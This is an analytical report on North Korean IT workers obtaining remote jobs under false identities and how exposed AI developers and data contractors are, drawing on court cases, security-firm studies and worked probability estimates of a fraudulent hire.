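# Fraudulent remote hires as a route into AI developers and their data contractors

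## How do North Korean workers get remote jobs, and where does the AI industry hire remotely?

North Korean IT workers are programmers and other technical workers whom the North Korean state sends or directs to earn money from foreign companies under false identities. They take remote jobs and freelance contracts, do the work, and hand most of their pay to their government. The United States and its allies say the government spends this money on nuclear weapons and ballistic missiles. These workers are the best-documented example of the fraudulent remote hire, someone who gets remote work under a false, stolen or borrowed identity. A fraudulent remote hire is also an insider in the security sense, because the organisation granted them access.

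AI developers, the companies that build AI models or products based on them, compete for the same kinds of engineers. Many also buy training data from outside companies whose workers they never see. How exposed they are to fraudulent hires depends on how those workers get placed in jobs and which AI jobs a person can get and keep without anyone meeting them.

### One placement, from persona to wages

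A case from Nashville, Tennessee, shows the basic method. According to the Justice Department's summary of the indictment, North Korean nationals used the stolen identity of a US citizen, "Andrew M.", to get remote jobs at American media, technology and financial companies. The companies shipped laptops addressed to Andrew M. to the homes of Matthew Knoot, where he allegedly ran a laptop farm from about July 2022 to August 2023. Knoot was later sentenced to 18 months in prison, according to the Justice Department's *Two U.S. Nationals Sentenced for Facilitating Fraudulent Remote Information Technology Worker Schemes*.

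"Andrew M." was a persona, an identity with a résumé, profiles and documents that a worker uses to apply for jobs. Some personas are invented, but the FBI says that most of the names and addresses workers give to employers belong to other people, according to Help Net Security's *FBI raids 40+ laptop farms helping North Korea pocket US tech salaries* (2026). Fortune describes workers using AI to build personas around real, verified identities so that the personas pass background checks. An ordinary background check can confirm that Andrew M. exists and has no criminal record, but it can't confirm that the applicant is Andrew M.

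The workers then apply for jobs in bulk. The security company Huntress found at least five operatives who between them applied for as many as 60 jobs a day, according to ITPro's *US raids laptop farms used to funnel $3 million to North Korea*. At that volume, they can find work even if most applications fail, and an application is weak evidence that the worker wanted that particular employer.

The worker may take the interview, often with AI assistance, or have someone else take it. The FBI's *Alert to Countries, Companies, and Other Entities Regarding North Korean IT Workers* (2026) warns that workers increasingly use stand-ins to set up accounts, attend interviews and even meet clients in person. Dustin Volz of the New York Times, citing a later FBI notice, reports in *FBI disrupts Pyongyang revenue stream* that some paid accomplices have completed urine tests and submitted fingerprints.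 Meeting a candidate is therefore weaker evidence that the hire is genuine than it seems, unless the person who attends the meeting also does the job.

After the offer, the employer sends a laptop, and the scheme needs a facilitator, someone outside North Korea who lends an identity, receives equipment or attends interviews for the worker. A laptop farm is a place where a facilitator keeps employers' laptops running so that workers abroad can control them while appearing to log in from an American home. Facilitators host anywhere from a handful of machines to hundreds. The FBI says workers look for facilitators who are under financial stress. Adam Meyers of the security company CrowdStrike told Volz that facilitators tend to start with easy money and become too involved to get out easily as the requests grow.

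The workers then do the job more or less normally. Fortune reports that they write and test code, discuss bugs and join the team's video calls, and that many live in groups of four or five in China or Russia. According to the FBI alert, workers often operate in teams, and the person using an account may change with the time of day. An FBI official told Volz that they also pass work to subcontractors in places like Pakistan and Nigeria. An employer may therefore have given one login to several people in more than one country.

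Wages also often pass through a third party, who receives them in a bank account and forwards them abroad for a fee, according to the FBI alert. An indictment that the Justice Department (2025) announced describes jobs at 64 or more US companies. Ten of those companies paid $866,255, most of which the defendants allegedly laundered through a Chinese bank account. Help Net Security repeats an FBI estimate that the state keeps 85–90% of what the workers earn. Some workers also take data, or threaten to leak it after the employer fires them, but the usual aim is steady pay.

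When the Justice Department announced charges against 14 North Koreans in a Missouri case, the deputy attorney general said the North Korean government "directs IT workers to gain employment through fraud". The accused allegedly worked for two state-controlled businesses, Yanbian Silverstar in China and Volasys Silverstar in Russia, and superiors ordered some of them to earn at least $10,000 a month, according to ITPro's *US charges 14 members of North Korean IT worker scam*. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Clandestine IT Worker Network Funding the DPRK’s Weapons Programs* names another company, Korea Sobaeksu Trading Company. The command structure is less firmly proven than the laptop farms, where courts have convicted facilitators, because indictments contain only allegations and sanctions do not require a trial.

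### How large the scheme is

The United States and ten allies issued the alert on 31 July 2026. The Straits Times' *US, allies issue alert to companies over North Korea IT workers* lists the allies as Japan, South Korea, Australia, Canada, France, Germany, Italy, the Netherlands, New Zealand and Britain. The alert does not include a count of workers or victims, but the head of the FBI's cyber division speaks of "thousands" of workers.

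On 13 October 2026 US authorities announced two actions that press accounts tend to conflate. In Texas, FBI agents searched more than 40 suspected laptop farms between 21 and 25 September and seized about 187 devices, but arrested no facilitators. Separately, an indictment in Ohio charged two US nationals, ten China-based defendants and two people whose names remain under seal. According to dpa-AFX's *187 Computer Devices Used By NKorean IT Workers Seized*, the Ohio scheme allegedly ran from 2019 to about July 2025 and placed workers at more than 70 US companies, for roughly $3 million. Nobody has published how many employers the Texas devices came from. An FBI agent suggested that each laptop could represent one company, but the 187 devices include switching equipment as well as laptops.

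Three million dollars across 70 companies is about $43,000 per company, well under a year's pay for an American software engineer. Either most of these jobs ended within months, or investigators traced only part of the money. I doubt both explanations apply to any single case, but short stays would considerably limit how much a worker could learn.

Official estimates of the schemes' total revenue are far larger than the amounts documented in court. The US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Facilitators of DPRK IT Worker Fraud Targeting U.S. Businesses* puts revenue at nearly $800 million in 2024, while the United Nations estimates $250 million to $600 million a year. A worker who just met the $10,000 monthly quota would bring in $120,000 a year. At that rate, it would take about 2,000 workers to reach the bottom of the UN range and about 6,700 to reach the Treasury figure. This rough calculation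 is consistent with "thousands" of workers, but it assumes that the quota is typical and that wages make up nearly all the revenue.

On 28 July 2026 Todd Hemmen, a senior FBI cyber official, told a conference that the bureau had within the past week found a North Korean remote worker "working for the federal government". He did not name the agency. The experts quoted in Federal News Network's *FBI investigating North Korean remote IT staffer working for US agency* (2026) thought the person was very probably a contractor, since direct federal employees go through extensive identity and background checks. If they are right, the worker bypassed those checks by coming in through a supplier. In an earlier case, a Maryland man received a 15-month sentence for letting a North Korean in China work on software contracts for the Federal Aviation Administration.

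### What AI companies have that others do not

An AI model is a program whose behaviour depends mostly on a very large set of numbers called the model weights. During training, software sets the weights by repeatedly showing the model examples, measuring how far its output is from the desired output, and adjusting the numbers slightly. Anyone with the finished weights and suitable hardware can run the model without repeating the training.

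Training code is the software that prepares the examples, spreads the work across thousands of chips and makes the adjustments. It also contains a developer's methods, including many small choices that a competitor would otherwise have to find by experiment. Training data are the examples themselves. Much of this data is text, images and computer code from the web, but developers also pay people to produce examples for particular skills. This paid work, called annotation, involves labelling, writing or grading examples to train or evaluate a model. An annotator might compare two answers to a medical question and mark the better one, or write a programming problem and tests that a correct solution must pass. A data contractor is a company that recruits annotators.

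### Who does the work, and who meets them

Governments have named the AI industry as a target, though only in passing. *U.S., Japan, and ROK Join Mandiant*, a State Department text about an August 2025 forum in Tokyo, includes "AI industries" in a list of attendees and calls the listed companies common targets, but gives no cases. Interview data from the identity-software company Okta are more specific about which employers attract these applicants. AI companies publish little about how they verify the people they hire, so any description of their workforce is largely inferred from how software companies normally recruit.

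Staff jobs at AI laboratories, which develop the most capable models, are probably the hardest to get this way. Recruiters find many candidates through referrals, published research and previous employers, and candidates go through several rounds of technical interviews. Most of these jobs are also based in an office. A stand-in can get through one meeting, but would struggle to come in every week and do the research. Fully remote jobs are the exception, and for those, protection against fraud depends on whether the laboratory insists on meeting the person face to face at some point.

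Laboratories also give accounts to contractors who do jobs such as IT support, software testing and model evaluation. Typically a supplier proposes candidates, a manager at the laboratory speaks to them by video, and the supplier keeps the identity documents. Some of these contractors work entirely remotely. Donald Blersch, a former US official, told Federal News Network that support contractors can reach corporate networks and information even when their task is unrelated to the sensitive work. He was talking about government suppliers, but his argument isn't specific to government.

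The supplier is often a staffing firm, which recruits people and places them with clients. There is direct evidence of this route, though not from AI companies. The FBI said in a July 2025 notice that contract work through third-party companies is a common way for North Korean workers to find employment. According to ITPro, CrowdStrike found cases in which operatives got jobs through staffing firms and redirected the clients' laptops to laptop farms without the firms' knowledge. The client assumes that the staffing firm checked the person, and the firm never handles the client's equipment.

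AI start-ups look most like the scheme's usual victims, which according to Volz range from small start-ups to Fortune 500 companies. A start-up with a dozen people may hire an engineer after a few video calls with the founders, ship a laptop the same week and have no security staff. Many start-ups build products on an AI laboratory's model and have no valuable weights of their own, but a single engineer at a company that small may have access to nearly everything it has, including customers' data.

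Data contractors employ two quite different groups. The first is their own staff, the engineers and project managers who run the platform. They are hired much as they would be at other software companies, often remotely. They can matter even if there are few of them, because one platform may carry projects for several competing AI developers.

Gig workers in many countries do most of the annotation, and they sign up on a website. They usually take a skills test, sometimes an automated interview, and prove their identity by uploading a document and perhaps a photograph of their face. As a rule nobody meets them, and they work on their own computers, so there is no company laptop to receive and no need for a laptop farm. They do need a verified account, which its owner can let somebody else use for a fee, a practice known as account renting. The FBI alert describes nearly the same arrangement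 on freelance platforms in general, with third parties supplying images of their identity documents and North Korean workers doing the work. The allegations about the data contractor Mercor concern this part of the industry. Annotation may pay less than a salaried engineering job, but a team that has to meet a monthly quota could run several accounts at once. The FBI advises platforms to watch for that pattern, including unnaturally long working hours on a single account.

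## Are North Korean applicants seeking AI jobs in particular?

Reasonably good evidence shows that North Korean IT workers get more interviews at AI developers than they did in early 2023, but the evidence about their reasons for applying is much weaker. The increase could come from teams ordered to get inside AI developers. It could also come from teams that apply for every remote programming job they can find, with no particular interest in AI, because AI developers have been hiring fast.

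### Okta's count of interviews

The most detailed figures come from Okta's *North Korea’s IT Workers expand beyond US big tech* (Conant and Tilley, 2025), which linked more than 130 identities used by workers and facilitators to over 6,500 first interviews at more than 5,000 companies. The interviews took place over the four years to mid-2025, according to CyberScoop's *North Korea IT worker scheme swells beyond US companies*. That is about 50 interviews per identity but only 1.3 per company, so most of the companies must have held only one.

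The jobs were mostly ordinary remote software development, such as building websites or writing Java. About half the companies were outside the technology sector, and 27% were outside the United States.

Okta found a "marked increase" since mid-2023 in interviews at AI-focused organisations. This category includes both companies whose main product is AI and businesses that add AI to an existing product. Conant and Tilley show the increase in a quarterly chart, but they don't state the number of AI interviews or their share of the total in the text.

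Okta keeps the study's method secret so that North Korean workers don't learn how it tracks them, and it declined to tell reporters more, according to The Record's *North Korea IT worker scheme expanding to more industries*. It attributes an identity to North Korea using technical traces, behaviour and reports from employers. Conant and Tilley acknowledge that people who secretly hold several remote jobs at once can look like these workers, so a few of the 130 identities may not be North Korean. They say that briefings with other security companies, police and targeted employers support their attributions, but outsiders can't check this. They also say the sample covers a small part of the scheme and is probably skewed towards American employers.

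A rising count of AI interviews is also hard to interpret because the whole scheme is growing. CyberScoop reports that CrowdStrike handled 320 cases involving North Korean workers in the year to August 2025 and put the growth in their activity at 220%. If AI interviews grew at that rate, they would more than triple in a year without becoming a larger share of the total. The comparison is rough because CrowdStrike counts incidents it investigated, while Okta counts interviews.

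The AI category may have grown too. A business that added a chatbot to its product in 2024 could have been classified as "AI-focused" from that year, even if North Korean workers had been applying there since 2021. Okta doesn't explain how it classified companies over time, so it is unclear whether this affects the chart.

### Following demand or choosing AI

Conant and Tilley judge that the workers are probably applying opportunistically to a growing number of AI jobs rather than diverting effort from other industries. They say the rise "appears proportional" to the demand for developers, but they don't publish the vacancy count needed to check this. Okta sells protection against this kind of hire and would profit from a more alarming conclusion, so its judgement deserves some weight.

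A proper test would compare AI developers' share of the interviews with their share of suitable vacancies, meaning remote jobs that these workers could plausibly do. If both shares rose from 5% to 10%, the workers would only have followed the job market. If AI developers' share of the interviews rose to 20% instead, it would be twice their share of suitable vacancies.

Even if AI developers were over-represented among interviews, that wouldn't prove that the workers preferred AI, because an employer has to agree to an interview. Conant and Tilley point out that companies rushing to expand their engineering teams may screen applicants less carefully. If AI developers invited fake applicants to interview at twice the average rate, they would be over-represented by a factor of two even if the workers had no preference. Applications would be a better measure, since the worker alone decides where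 to send them.

Workers with monthly earnings quotas have an obvious reason to favour well-paid work, so even a real preference for AI jobs could just be a preference for money. To find evidence that the state wants access to AI systems, researchers would have to compare applications for AI jobs with applications for other remote jobs that pay about as much and are about as easy to get.

A deliberate campaign should leave some other signs:

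- **Repeated attempts at a few employers.** A team that wanted to enter a particular laboratory would come back with new personas after each rejection. Okta's average of 1.3 interviews per company suggests that this was rare in its sample. Recorded Future's *PurpleDelta's Fraudulent Employment Operations* does describe workers who applied for the same job under several personas. But those workers were also applying in bulk, so they may only have been improving their odds.
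- **Jobs chosen for their access.** The team would seek work on training systems or model storage, even where an ordinary web development job was easier to get or paid more. The most common roles in Okta's data are the ordinary ones.
- **Interest that outlasts a hiring boom.** If AI hiring slowed and the workers kept applying to AI developers at the same rate, demand would no longer explain their behaviour. Okta's interviews do drop around Western holidays, which Conant and Tilley put down to slower hiring. This is weak evidence of opportunism, because even a determined spy can't get an interview while the recruiters are away.
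- **Instructions from managers.** This would be the best evidence, and investigators have seen inside at least one team.

Nisos, a company that investigates employment fraud and other threats from people, describes that team in *People, Process, Personas*. The team's 22 operatives sent at least 166,893 applications in roughly nine months, or about 28 per operative per day. Team leads set priorities and told operatives which jobs to avoid. Nisos reports that the team avoided cybersecurity roles, where colleagues might expose it, and was trying to earn money from actual employment. The published summary mentions no instruction to favour AI developers. One team can't represent thousands of workers, but this one shows that managers can steer applications.

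At least one worker appears to have chosen employers by sector. According to The Record, Google's Threat Intelligence Group described a worker who ran at least 12 personas in late 2024 and sought jobs with several European organisations, particularly in defence and government. Neither Okta nor Nisos describes an equivalent for AI, which would be a set of personas that kept applying to model developers and ignored similar jobs elsewhere.

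The evidence favours Okta's explanation for most of the applications. It is much less useful for judging whether a small group is targeting AI developers, because a few dozen carefully chosen applications could go unnoticed among 6,500 interviews, and a team trying to stay hidden for years would probably take more care than the people behind the identities that Okta managed to track.

### Amazon's figures and the 2026 reports

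Amazon has separate evidence from applications to its own jobs. In *How Amazon's CSO defends against efforts by North Korean IT workers* (Kell, 2025), its chief security officer, Stephen Schmidt, said the company had identified and blocked more than 1,800 North Korean attempts to get IT roles. The count begins in April 2024 and includes attempts to get in through contractors, according to HR Grapevine's *Amazon warns HR as job applications from North Korean imposters surge* (2025). Attempts rose by an average of 27% per quarter in 2025, a rate that would multiply them by about 2.6 over four quarters.

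These figures cover all jobs, and Schmidt gave no separate number for AI. Amazon also spent two years improving its detection, so some of the growth may come from catching applicants it would previously have missed.

According to the summary in Newser's *Amazon* (2025), Schmidt made a general observation in a LinkedIn post of 19 December 2025 that the applicants increasingly target AI-related roles, partly because there are so many more of them. Okta's explanation is similar. Kell puts more weight on the high salaries and access to valuable data that the jobs offer. CyberInsider mentions that remote work is common in AI and machine learning and that identity checks there can be inconsistent. All three explanations are paraphrases, and of the reasons they give, only access to data would suggest an interest in AI beyond wages.

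Schmidt and Okta also mean different things by an AI job, since Schmidt is talking about roles and Okta classifies employers. A web developer at an AI start-up would appear in Okta's AI figures but wouldn't hold an AI role in Schmidt's sense. Both sources point to an increase, but Amazon's experience can't confirm the size of the increase in Okta's chart.

The Financial Times returned to the subject on 15 March 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Fake Worker Scams Swamp Remote Hires*. Realtid's *Presterade bäst på bolaget*, a Swedish summary of the newspaper's report, says that AI and machine-learning roles have been especially exposed. The summary gives no figure for this and goes straight on to Amazon's blocked applicants, so the newspaper may have been repeating Schmidt's observation. If so, its report adds little to the evidence.

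Other security companies published new findings in 2026, but they don't separate AI roles from other technology jobs:

- CrowdStrike (2026) attributes 47% of state-sponsored "hands-on-keyboard" operations against technology companies to Famous Chollima, its name for a North Korean group that runs IT worker schemes. These are operations in which a person works inside the victim's systems, as opposed to leaving the work to malware. The figure covers April 2025 to March 2026. CrowdStrike considers the group's main motive financial, and where it discusses AI capabilities as a likely target, it is writing about China.
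- Microsoft's warning of March 2026 concerns software development and IT support, according to Dagens' *North Koreans use AI to land jobs in Western companies*. The workers study job listings to see which skills employers want and then adjust their applications. This would produce more AI applications whenever employers advertised more AI jobs.
- Recorded Future sorted more than 1,100 companies to which one group had applied in late 2024 and early 2025. About 41% were in IT and software, 26% in staffing and consulting, and 10% in healthcare and biotechnology. It didn't use an AI category.

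Recorded Future found workers employed at ten or more organisations, including an AI company. The operator with the AI job was recorded interviewing under a different name at a physical therapy technology company. This looks more like a worker filling a quota than someone sent to infiltrate the AI industry, though an infiltrator might also seek other work for cover or extra money. By September 2026 Huntress was seeing applications in healthcare, sales and marketing, according to TechRadar's *North Korea expands fraudulent job resumes to target marketing*. That range is also consistent with workers taking whatever remote jobs they can get.

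A few cases involve AI roles directly. Nisos' *From Red Flags to Laptop Farms* describes an application that Nisos itself received in June 2025 from a suspected North Korean worker posing as a lead AI architect. Nisos doesn't develop AI models, so the applicant was probably using AI experience as a selling point. Such experience is easy to invent. The workers whom Recorded Future observed had set up a version of ChatGPT to write senior engineers' résumés tailored to any job description. A European worker also told The Stack that a deepfake of him had reached interviews for top AI roles, but his account alone doesn't establish who made the deepfake.

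### The fake portal for AI and cryptocurrency jobs

In November 2025 the security company Validin found that North Korean operators had built a fake recruitment site, Lenvny, which imitated the hiring platform Lever. According to Validin's *Inside DPRK’s Fake Job Platform Targeting U.S. AI Talent* (2025), the site advertised fake jobs at Anthropic, Yuga Labs, Anchorage Digital, 1kx, Gate, AppDupe, RealT, NYDIG and Digital Currency Group. Anthropic is the only AI laboratory among them, and most of the others work in cryptocurrency. One of the fake jobs was for a product manager working on Claude, Anthropic's AI model, according to Lyngaas's *North Korean operatives running fake job portal targeting US AI firms*.

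The site was designed to infect applicants' computers. In this type of operation, a supposed recruiter contacts someone on LinkedIn and sends them to an application form. The form asks for their current employer, résumé and links to their programming work, then asks them to record a short video. An error message says the camera isn't working and gives instructions for fixing it. When the applicant copies the instructions, the page secretly replaces them with a command that downloads malware if the applicant pastes and runs it.

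Security companies call this long-running campaign Contagious Interview. It affected more than 230 people between January and March 2025, according to SentinelOne's *Contagious Interview*. Validin's chief executive, Kenneth Kinion, told Lyngaas that he didn't know of any victims of the new portal.

The operators of this fake application platform weren't trying to get hired, although Kell mentions what is apparently the same platform as a way to "get hired at major AI companies". A fraudulent remote hire receives only the access that goes with one job, whereas someone who infects an applicant's computer may be able to use accounts that a real employee already has. If the victim later joins an AI developer and the malware is still there, the attackers may gain access to that company too. Identity checks wouldn't prevent this, because the new employee is who they claim to be.

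A fake job advertisement can endanger a company other than the one it names. A cryptocurrency engineer who applied for a fake Anthropic job on a work laptop, for example, would expose their current employer. The engineer might also be slow to report a problem because, as Kinion pointed out, many applicants don't want their employer to know they are looking for another job.

Validin argues that the choice of companies reflects North Korea's interest in AI research, cryptocurrency and skilled developers, and says that AI engineers may have access to model weights and unreleased features. This is plausible. The operators had to choose which companies to imitate, so the portal is stronger evidence of an interest in people who work in AI than a rise in ordinary job applications would be. But Anthropic's name would also attract engineers from other industries, including those with access to cryptocurrency.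 The fake Anthropic vacancies covered finance and business development as well as research, which suggests that the portal was not meant only for people who handle model weights.

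## Has an AI developer hired one, and how likely is it?

The best-documented placement at an AI developer was at a California defence contractor that builds AI-powered equipment. No AI laboratory appears to have announced that it hired a North Korean IT worker, so any estimate for the laboratories has to start from how often fake applicants succeed at other companies, which mostly hire differently.

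### The defence contractor in California

In June 2025 the Justice Department announced an indictment in Massachusetts over a scheme that placed remote workers at more than 100 US companies between about 2021 and October 2024. One victim was the defence contractor, which the department didn't name. Between about 19 January and 2 April 2024, a conspirator overseas remotely used one of the contractor's laptops and opened its files without authorisation. The stolen data included technical information marked as controlled under the International Traffic in Arms Regulations, the US export rules for military technology.

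The scheme relied on laptop farms, where devices called KVM switches let someone abroad operate a computer's keyboard, screen and mouse. Two of the facilitators, the US nationals Kejia Wang and Zhenxing Wang, also created shell companies to make the workers seem to come from legitimate American businesses. The department describes these methods for the scheme as a whole and doesn't explain how the worker got into this contractor. The contractor may have hired the persona directly or accepted a worker through one of the shell companies.

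One of the scheme's facilitators in California was an active-duty member of the US military with a Secret security clearance, according to a charging document cited by CIO Dive. Someone like that could be very useful for getting a worker into a defence company, but connecting this person with the contractor would be a guess.

Kejia Wang pleaded guilty in September 2025 and Zhenxing Wang in January 2026. They received 108 and 92 months in prison, and the court ordered them to forfeit $600,000 in total, according to the Justice Department. Eight other defendants remain at large. Both men admitted conspiracy to commit wire fraud and money laundering, and Kejia Wang also admitted conspiracy to commit identity theft. Neither man was convicted of taking the contractor's files. The pleas establish that the scheme existed, but the account of the theft comes from prosecutors' documents, which no trial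 has tested.

The contractor isn't an AI laboratory, and the department describes the stolen files as technical data, without mentioning model weights or training code. But the contractor had a legal duty to keep controlled files away from unauthorised foreigners, and someone abroad still had access to them for up to ten weeks. An ordinary AI start-up has no such duty and probably guards its files less carefully.

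The other known placement is the worker whom Recorded Future, a security company, found at an unnamed AI company. The evidence for that case is Recorded Future's own observations.

### What AI companies have disclosed

Google has come closest to saying directly whether it has hired one. Iain Mulholland, a senior director of security engineering at Google Cloud, said in April 2025 that North Korean workers had been among Google's job candidates but that the company had hired none of them, according to CyberScoop's *North Korean operatives have infiltrated hundreds of Fortune 500 companies* (2025). His statement presumably covers Google DeepMind, the AI laboratory Google owns, but it may not cover people who work at Google and are employed by a supplier. Mulholland also warned companies in general, "If you're not seeing this, it's because you're not detecting it", and Google too may have hired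 some without detecting them.

Amazon, whose businesses include building AI models, has disclosed that one fraudulent remote worker got in. ITPro's *Amazon CSO Stephen Schmidt says the company has rejected more than 1,800* (2025) describes the person as a systems development contractor, and neither ITPro nor the other press accounts call the job an AI role. Commands typed on the worker's laptop took more than 110 milliseconds to reach Amazon's systems in Seattle, whereas commands from a worker in the United States would have taken tens of milliseconds. Schmidt, Amazon's security chief, said the company wouldn't have found the worker if it hadn't been looking for North Koreans, according to eSecurity Planet's *Amazon Detects North Korean IT Infiltrator via Latency Clues*.

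At least one small AI company has described a near miss. Jason Rebholz, who runs an AI security start-up, said he was almost fooled by someone who used a deepfake (an AI-generated likeness) to apply for a security research job. ThaiCERT's *AI Security Startup CEO Shares Near-Miss With Deepfake Job Applicant* (2026) says people believe the scam is linked to North Korean workers, which is weaker than attributing it to them.

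OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Mistral do not appear to have disclosed a fraudulent remote hire or an attempted one, though a passing remark in an interview or a long security report would be easy to miss. The allegations about Mercor concern a data contractor's workforce, not an AI developer's own staff.

This silence is weak evidence that the laboratories have avoided the problem, because a company that discovers a fraudulent hire can usually dismiss them quietly and has little to gain from telling its customers. Charles Carmakal of Mandiant, Google's security consultancy, told reporters that hundreds of Fortune 500 companies had hired these workers. He said nearly every security chief he had spoken to about the problem had admitted hiring at least one. Few companies have said so publicly, though KnowBe4, a security company, disclosed that it had hired a North Korean worker in 2024.

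A laboratory's silence is weak evidence that it has not hired a North Korean worker. If someone starts with a 30% chance that a given laboratory has hired one, and expects one in 20 such employers to announce it, hearing nothing should lower their estimate to about 29%. Silence is stronger evidence against a disaster, such as the publication of a laboratory's model weights, because the laboratory would find that much harder to hide.

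Carmakal's figure may be too high, because companies go to Mandiant when they have been attacked and its clients probably have more trouble than most. DTEX, which sells software for detecting malicious insiders, told CyberScoop that 7% of its customers had North Korean operatives working as full-time employees with privileged access. DTEX considers its customers a fair cross-section of the 2,000 largest companies. Carmakal's "hundreds" of the Fortune 500 would be at least 40%. Part of the gap must arise because Carmakal included any operative a company had ever hired, while DTEX counted only full-time employees with privileged access.

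### How many fake applicants get through

Investigators have counted successes in three sets of applicants, using different units each time. The security company Material Security tracked suspected North Korean personas through hiring at organisations it monitors. Over one year, 2,429 personas made contact, 1,100 reached an interview or a later stage, and 27, or one in 90, reached onboarding, according to Help Net Security's *Suspected North Korean IT workers reached onboarding at companies with open data*. Material counts offer letters and background checks as onboarding, as well as first-day IT setup, so some of the 27 may never have received a login.

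Nisos (2026) documented mass job applications by a cell of 22 operatives. Between December 2024 and September 2025, the cell took part in more than 21,645 interviews and received at least 76 job offers. Nisos' *Inside a DPRK Employment Fraud Operation* says that 0.35% of applications led to an offer, but this seems to be a mistake, because 76 offers is 0.35% of the interviews and only about 0.05% of the applications.

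The Wall Street Journal followed a smaller team for more than a year. In just over three months, the team applied to more than 1,000 companies in the United States and Britain and received at least nine offers, according to The Asia Business Daily's *Using AI to Answer Interview Questions and Alter Faces*.

| Who was counted | Unit | Total | Successes | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Material's personas, one year | Persona | 2,429 | 27 onboarding | 1 in 90 |
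| Material's organisations, latest 30 days | Organisation contacted | 99 | 4 with a persona in onboarding | 1 in 25 |
| The cell studied by Nisos | Application | 166,893 | 76 offers | 1 in 2,200 |
| The same cell | Interview | 21,645 | 76 offers | 1 in 285 |
| The Journal's team | Company applied to | Over 1,000 | At least 9 offers | About 1 in 110 |

Most of the variation in success rates comes from whether they are measured per application or per operative. An operative who gets one offer from 200 applications has a 99.5% failure rate per application but still has a job. The cell's operatives averaged 3.5 offers each in about nine months, with salaries between roughly $55,000 and $230,000 a year, so the work was profitable even at this failure rate.

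These figures leave out people nobody suspected. Material can only track personas it has recognised, and the most convincing ones are presumably harder to recognise. If those personas also get hired more often, the true success rate is higher than one in 90. But Material only suspects that these people are North Korean workers, and some may be ordinary fraudsters.

### A worked estimate for one company

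If 50 personas approach a company and each independently has a 1-in-90 chance of reaching onboarding, the chance that all 50 fail is (89/90)^50, or about 57%. The chance that at least one succeeds is therefore about 43%.

The 43% estimate is too high for a single company. Material's 1 in 90 is the chance that a persona reaches onboarding at any of the organisations it approaches, and 41% of the personas appeared at more than one. Fifteen appeared at ten or more, one of them at 19, so the average was at least 1.46 organisations per persona. If each of the 27 successful personas reached onboarding at only one organisation, the chance per approach is at most about 1 in 131, and the chance that at least one of 50 approaches succeeds is at most 32%. With an average of two organisations per persona, it would be 24%.

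Material's count by organisation avoids this problem. In the latest 30 days, 232 personas contacted 99 organisations. At least one persona reached an interview or offer at 42 of them, and a persona reached onboarding at four of the 99 (about 4%).

The latest month's 4% rate is a poor guide to the whole year, because it would imply about 48 onboardings and Material counted 27 personas. Either that month was unusually bad or one persona accounted for more than one of the four organisations. If the 27 were spread evenly over the year, with about 99 organisations contacted each month, an organisation that heard from these personas every month would have about a 24% chance of at least one onboarding in a year, compared with 39% at a steady 4% a month.

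The estimate also depends on the assumption that each persona succeeds or fails independently. A company with careful recruiters will probably reject nearly all of them, while a careless one may accept several. Carmakal said some security chiefs had admitted to hiring a dozen or a few dozen such workers. If successes cluster, the typical company's risk is below the average and the careless companies' risk is far above it.

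The chance that at least one AI developer has hired a North Korean worker is far higher than the chance that any particular developer has. If 200 AI start-ups each had a 2% chance of hiring one in a given year, there would be a 98% chance that at least one did, and the expected number would be four. The 2% is only illustrative, but it is lower than any of the yearly estimates above. It seems very likely that several small AI developers have employed these workers without any public record.

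### What the new accounts could open

Material also inventoried sensitive files at the four organisations where a persona had recently reached onboarding. The organisations differed greatly in how widely people had shared those files.

At the first organisation, almost nobody except the owners could open the sensitive files, which included roughly 15 million containing source code and 130,000 containing bank details. At the second, about 400,000 files contained Social Security numbers and about 345,000 contained bank details. Anyone with a company account, including a new hire, or anyone with a link could open 68% of the Social Security files and 71% of the bank files.

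The third had about 14 million source-code files, and anyone with the web address could read roughly 1,900 of them. The fourth and smallest had about 1.5 million source-code files and some private cryptographic keys, which can let their holder decrypt data or pose as a trusted system. It had shared 21% of its financial files beyond their owners.

Help Net Security doesn't report that any persona opened these files, so the inventory measures exposure, not theft. It still suggests that how an employer controls access to files can matter more than which job the persona is hired for. The most junior person at the second company could read the kind of bank files that a senior engineer at the first probably couldn't.

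### Why a laboratory's odds may be different

The success rate for staff jobs at AI laboratories is probably much lower than 1 in 90, because most of these jobs require regular office attendance and many candidates are recommended by someone who has worked with them. If this reduces each persona's chance of being hired to 1 in 1,000, the chance that at least one of 50 personas is hired would be about 5%.

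A large number of applicants could undo much of that protection. With 500 personas, each with the same 1-in-1,000 chance, the chance that at least one is hired rises to 39%. Nobody outside the laboratories knows how many such applications they receive, but Carmakal says every Fortune 500 company has at least dozens and perhaps hundreds. A famous laboratory that pays very well could easily attract as many.

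Referrals help only if the person recommending the candidate is genuine. The operatives Nisos investigated gave references for one another's personas, so a call to a former "manager" might have reached another member of the team. A current employee's recommendation is harder to fake, unless a fraudulent worker has already been hired. Another indictment in the Justice Department's June 2025 announcement describes such a case at a virtual-currency company in Serbia. The company allegedly hired a North Korean under the name Bryan Cho and later, on his recommendation, hired "Peter Xiao", also a North Korean.

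Specialist interviews should be a stronger barrier, since a candidate for a research job may have to explain why an experiment failed or defend a decision in their own published work. AI assistance could also help fraudulent candidates most in these interviews. The Nisos cell placed transparent ChatGPT windows over its video calls, so an operative could read an answer while appearing to look at the interviewer. Sometimes an American stand-in sat in front of the camera while an operative supplied technical answers remotely. The operatives also used apps to practise their accents.

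Okta's *How AI services power the DPRK’s IT contracting scams* (2025) describes AI services that write and criticise résumés, test whether an application is likely to pass automated screening, and run mock interviews by webcam. Facilitators and workers can also use AI to translate and summarise their messages, which makes it easier to hold several jobs at once.

OpenAI (2025) may have seen the same activity among its own users. It banned accounts potentially used to support a deceptive employment scheme, with methods matching those that Microsoft and Google had attributed to a scheme possibly connected to North Korea. OpenAI said it couldn't determine the users' locations or nationalities. Because the bans involved users of its products, they aren't evidence about who applies to work at OpenAI.

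One of the few detailed cases of a suspected fraudulent application for an AI job is the one Nisos received for its own AI architect vacancy. Infosecurity Magazine's *North Korean Hiring Fraud Runs on AI and US Laptop Farms* reports that the résumé copied the job advertisement almost word for word and listed tools that hadn't existed when the candidate supposedly used them. During the interviews the candidate's eyes moved as if reading, and Nisos concluded that an AI tool was supplying the answers. The interviewers then invented a hurricane and asked how it had affected the candidate's home in Florida, and the candidate reported minor rain and wind.

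That candidate failed in front of fraud investigators, so the case is a poor guide to how an ordinary interview panel would do. The cell's overall record is more useful. It used AI throughout and still needed about 285 interviews for each offer, which doesn't suggest that AI made its operatives impressive candidates. However, there is no comparable figure for operatives without AI, and these interviews took place in 2024 and 2025. A better model might answer technical questions well enough to pass, but it would have more trouble inventing former colleagues whom the interviewers could phone.

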